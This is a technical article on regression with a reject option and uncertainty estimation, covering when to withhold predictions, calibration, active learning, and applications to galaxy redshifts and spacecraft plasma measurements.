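Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the best rule for withholding predictions under squared error. Each withheld prediction incurs a fixed penalty λ, and each prediction given incurs its squared error. If f is known, the expected squared error at x is the noise variance there, so the rule gives a prediction only where that variance is at most λ. To withhold a fixed share of predictions, such as 20%, the user sets λ so that the noise variance exceeds it at 20% of inputs. No other rule that withholds the same share has a lower average error, because swapping a retained input for a withheld one would replace a smaller expected error with a larger one. The same argument applies to a fitted model if the total expected squared error at x replaces the noise variance.

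This rule uses only the order of the variances. Conformal multipliers and the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues preserve that order, so they don't change which predictions the user withholds. Setting the threshold requires no measured outputs. Denis and colleagues estimate the variance function from labelled data, then set the threshold with a second data set that contains only inputs. With 1,000 such inputs and a target of withholding 20% of predictions, the actual share is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points.

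Keeping the error below a set limit requires correctly scaled variances as well as a correct ranking. Suppose the inputs fall into five equally large groups with expected squared errors of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 1. The table shows the RMSE of the retained predictions. The last column gives the RMSE a model would predict for itself if its ranking were correct but all its variances were ten times too small.

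| Share retained | RMSE, correct ranking | RMSE, two worst groups swapped | Predicted RMSE, variances too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Withholding the worst fifth of the predictions lowers the RMSE by 41%. Swapping the two worst fifths in the ranking removes that gain, but does no harm if the user keeps only 60% of the predictions, because the user then withholds both. When the share to keep is fixed, the overconfident model selects the same predictions as a calibrated one. But if the user wants an RMSE of at most 0.1, only 20% of the predictions qualify under the correct variances. Under the overconfident variances, 80% appear to qualify, but their actual RMSE is 0.31.

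Labelled held-out data would expose this mistake, because the user can directly measure the error at each share of predictions retained. These measurements are enough to control the average error of the retained predictions. Setting a limit for each prediction requires variances calibrated at each input, which is much harder to check.

### Recent tests of abstention

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained neural networks to predict a value and a 95% interval and to decline some inputs. On 18 tabular data sets, answering about 75% of inputs lowered the RMSE by a median of 21% compared with a similar network that answered everything, and answering about 55% lowered it by a median of 31%. The reduction at 55% ranged from 88% for video transcoding times to 8% for power-plant output. They describe the noise in the power-plant data as nearly constant, and declining inputs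 can't reduce the expected error when it is the same for every input.

They also tested simpler rules on trained models. Ranking inputs by the disagreement among five networks, a stand-in for model variance, did worse by RMSE than ranking by the width of the same networks' intervals on 18 of 20 data sets. This is expected when the test and training data come from the same source, because most of the error is then probably noise. A learned selection rule beat interval width on all 20 data sets, closing a median of 59% of the gap between width and an ideal ranking by the actual errors. No rule can close the whole gap, because the actual errors depend partly on chance.

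Interval width was a poor guide to whether an interval would contain the measurement. If the intervals were calibrated at each input, narrow and wide ones would miss equally often, and width would have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting misses. The observed AUROC was 0.38, so the narrow intervals missed more often. When the user kept about the narrowest 70%, 11.3% of the measurements fell outside their intervals, compared with 5.4% for the learned rule. A user who needs reliable intervals should therefore sometimes withhold different predictions from one who needs a low RMSE.

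Those results hold for familiar inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets under conditions absent from the training data, such as higher ship speeds or a new type of engine fault. For the 11 methods that always gave an interval, average coverage of 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75%.

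An ensemble of networks still tended to give wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals were no longer calibrated and covered only 60% of the measurements. Withholding the predictions with the widest intervals would still remove many of the worst errors, but the remaining errors would not reliably stay within a stated limit. The GP covered 70% of the measurements, with intervals that averaged 56% of the target's full range. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a GP with a squared exponential kernel covered every measurement, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's full range, which is little different from withholding the predictions.

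The twelfth method was a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to held-out measurements resembling the new inputs and returns an infinite interval when it has too few of them. It returned infinite intervals for 85% of the shifted inputs on average, and for 98% on the five data sets that required extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues consider this the appropriate response. But on one of those five, which involved predicting the strength of old concrete, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the inputs, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

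Answering a fixed share of inputs is a poor target when conditions may change. A user who always answers the best-ranked 80% of each new batch will answer 80% of a batch in which every prediction is bad. Keeping a variance threshold set on familiar data allows that share to fall, provided the model's variance rises away from the training data.

### Where another measurement helps

Withholding a prediction avoids an error but doesn't improve the model. To judge whether more data would help, the user has to look at the model variance and the noise variance separately. High model variance is a reason to take measurements near the input.

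When the noise variance is high, averaging repeated measurements helps to estimate f but does little to improve the prediction of a single future measurement. A more precise instrument would help with that prediction, and so would an additional input variable that explains part of the variation, because the noise includes every influence that the inputs leave out. If neither is available, the user has to accept the wide interval.

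If an input has model variance v and noise variance s, one measurement there reduces the model variance to vs/(v + s), a reduction of

v² / (v + s)

Active learning, which uses the model's output to choose where to measure next, can fail badly if it ignores this difference. Suppose the prior variance of f is 1, the noise variance is 2 at input C and 0.05 at input D, and the two inputs are far apart.

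| Input | Measurements so far | Model variance | Predictive variance | Reduction from one more measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 0.01 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.002 | 0.000002 |
| D | none | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A user who always measures where the predictive variance is highest will measure at C forever, because the predictive variance there can never fall below 2. These measurements soon add almost no information about f, while a single measurement at D would remove 95% of the model variance there. This problem can't arise when the noise is constant.

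Choosing the input with the highest model variance avoids this problem but ignores how much a measurement would reduce that variance. If two inputs both have a model variance of 0.5, one measurement lowers it by 0.45 where the noise variance is 0.05, but only by 0.05 where the noise variance is 5. A better criterion adds up the expected reduction over all the inputs that matter to the user, since a measurement also reduces the variance at nearby inputs. Any such criterion requires separating model variance from noise variance correctly, which FITC, for example, does not do.

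The remaining choice is whether to measure at new inputs or repeat earlier measurements. Suppose a user can take two measurements and wants to know f at two inputs one length-scale apart, where the prior variance is 1. The table gives the average model variance at these two inputs after both measurements.

| Noise variance | Both measurements at one input | One measurement at each input |
|---|---|---|
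| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Measuring at new inputs is much better than repeating measurements at old ones when the noise is low, but the choice hardly matters when the noise is high. This comparison assumes that the noise variance is known. If it isn't, a few repeats in each region are worth taking to estimate it.

### Discarding uncertain galaxies

Astronomers face these choices when they estimate redshifts. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, indicates its distance. Measuring it precisely requires a spectrum, which is slow to obtain, so large surveys estimate it from the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters. *GPZ* (Almosallam, Jarvis and Roberts, 2016) presents the GPz model, which was developed to make these estimates.

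GPz is a basis-function model, so its model variance can vanish far from the training data. It represents the redshift as a weighted sum of m bump-shaped functions φⱼ, each with its own centre, width and orientation:

f(x) = Σ wⱼφⱼ(x)

noise variance = exp(−b − Σ uⱼφⱼ(x))

Fitting shrinks the weights of unnecessary bumps towards zero. The method averages over the uncertainty in the weights wⱼ, which gives the model variance, but uses a single best estimate of b and the uⱼ. The number of operations grows in proportion to nm² if the number of bumps is at least the square of the number of inputs.

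Almosallam and colleagues trained on 100,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and tested on another 100,000. The inputs were each galaxy's brightness in five filters and the logarithm of the estimated error in each brightness, so the noise variance could depend on image quality. They sorted the test galaxies by predictive variance and computed the error on the most certain ones, increasing the share kept until it included the full set. The table compares GPz, using 100 bumps, with other methods. The RMSE is computed after dividing each error by one plus the redshift.

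| Method | RMSE, all galaxies | GPz's advantage, all galaxies | GPz's advantage, averaged over shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPz | 0.0388 | none | none |
| GPz with one length-scale for all bumps | 0.0413 | 6% | 11% |
| ANNz2 (a mix of machine-learning methods) | 0.0422 | 8% | 27% |
| FITC | 0.0427 | 9% | 4% |
| TPZ (a random forest) | 0.0628 | 38% | 60% |

GPz's lead over ANNz2 grew from 8% on the full set to an average of 27%, so its variance was better at identifying the unreliable estimates. Its lead over FITC shrank from 9% to 4%. FITC's variance therefore seems to have ranked the galaxies at least as well as GPz's, even though FITC's estimates were less accurate overall.

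Discarding galaxies also changes the sample, because all the methods were most certain about galaxies with redshifts below 0.6, so a strict threshold removes mainly the distant ones. Among distant galaxies, discarding sometimes increased the average bias of ANNz2, TPZ and FITC but tended to reduce GPz's. An astronomer who studies distant galaxies could lose most of them by applying one threshold to the whole survey.

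Almosallam and colleagues then looked at the two parts of the variance separately. Both rose quickly beyond a redshift of about 0.5, but noise was by far the larger at high redshifts. They concluded that more precise brightness measurements, or additional ones such as near-infrared, would be more useful than more training galaxies.

That advice is plausible, but the split is weak evidence for it. In a model with m weights, the ratio of model variance to noise variance, averaged over the n training inputs, can't exceed m/n. Here that limit is 100/100,000, or 0.1%, so noise had to dominate for typical galaxies whatever the data looked like. The noise variance also includes any detail that 100 bumps can't follow. The error had begun to level off at about 100 bumps, which suggests that 100 bumps miss little of this detail, but comparing the noise variance at 100 and 500 bumps would test this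 more directly.

Almosallam and colleagues caution that their training and test galaxies came from the same survey. In most applications, the images include much fainter galaxies than the spectra do, and a shortage of training data matters more. *Hybrid photometric redshifts for sources in the COSMOS and XMM-LSS fields* (2022) lists poor predictions for under-represented kinds of galaxies as one of GPz's two known faults. The other fault is that GPz always predicts a single Gaussian, even when the colours fit two quite different redshifts.

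Astronomers still use the method. *Making the most of pure parallels* (2025) applies it to images from the James Webb Space Telescope. *Machine learning analysis of Photometric data from the Dark Energy Survey* (2025) uses the version with varying noise because it can distinguish regions that need more data from regions that need more precise information.

### Which peaks count as signal

In the redshift example, the variance decides which predictions to keep. In the spacecraft data that Potter and colleagues analysed with HetNV, it decides whether a signal exists at all. A spacecraft in orbit moves through plasma, a gas of charged particles, and builds up an electric potential that can endanger equipment and astronauts. An instrument on board measures the current from ions in a series of energy bins. The current peaks at the energy

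E = ½mv² + qφ

where m, v and q are the ion's mass, speed and charge, and φ is the spacecraft's potential. Finding the peak therefore gives the potential. When the current is weak, the highest reading may be noise at an energy that makes no physical sense.

Ulrich, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Signal Extraction in Noisy Ionospheric Observations*, studied this problem in data from an instrument on the International Space Station. Instead of discarding every time point whose peak current was 0.15 nanoamperes or less, as was the earlier practice, they smoothed the currents over time and energy with a Vecchia GP, assuming constant noise, and subtracted an estimate of the instrument's background. They then rejected only the peaks they could not distinguish from zero. For seven hours of data, this reduced the number of rejected time points from 2,144 to 38.

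A lower rejection rate could also result from intervals that are too narrow, so Ulrich and colleagues compared the results with other instruments on the station and report closer agreement than before. The 38 rejected points lay in a narrow band of latitudes, and the team suggests that such points might help locate a known feature of the upper atmosphere. If so, the withheld readings are informative too, and treating them as randomly missing would be a mistake.

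Potter and colleagues applied HetNV to a related instrument, the Autonomous Plume Sentry. They keep a peak if its 95% interval for a new measurement excludes zero. Suppose a constant-noise model estimates a noise standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere and the model variance is negligible. The table shows how local noise estimates can reverse the constant-noise model's decision in either direction.

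| Smoothed peak current | Local noise standard deviation | Interval with constant noise | Interval with local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.11 to 0.89, keep | −0.28 to 1.28, reject |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.09 to 0.69, reject | 0.10 to 0.50, keep |

HetNV estimated the highest noise at high energies and low currents, which fits the instrument's known behaviour. The noise estimates also change the smoothed surface. In a window of about 12 hours, HetNV and the constant-noise model placed the peak in different energy bins at 21.5% of time points. Nobody knows where the true peaks were, so Potter and colleagues treat these differences as an effect of the uncertainty estimates rather than as proof of better detection.

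Their rule uses the predictive variance, although whether a current exists depends on f. If the smoothed current is 1, the model variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 1, then f is ten standard deviations above zero. But the interval for a new measurement runs from −0.97 to 2.97, so the rule rejects the peak. This caution has some value, because the rule tests the largest of many smoothed values, which is more likely than a typical one to be high by chance. An interval for f that allowed for this selection would address both problems.

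The printed settings also raise doubt. The stabilising constant α is large enough to inflate the noise estimate, as the section on residuals showed, and the shrinkage parameter is 5, although the method's formula allows values only up to 1. If the program does inflate the noise, it will reject real peaks. A comparison with a second instrument, like the one on the space station, could show this, but Potter and colleagues report none for these data.
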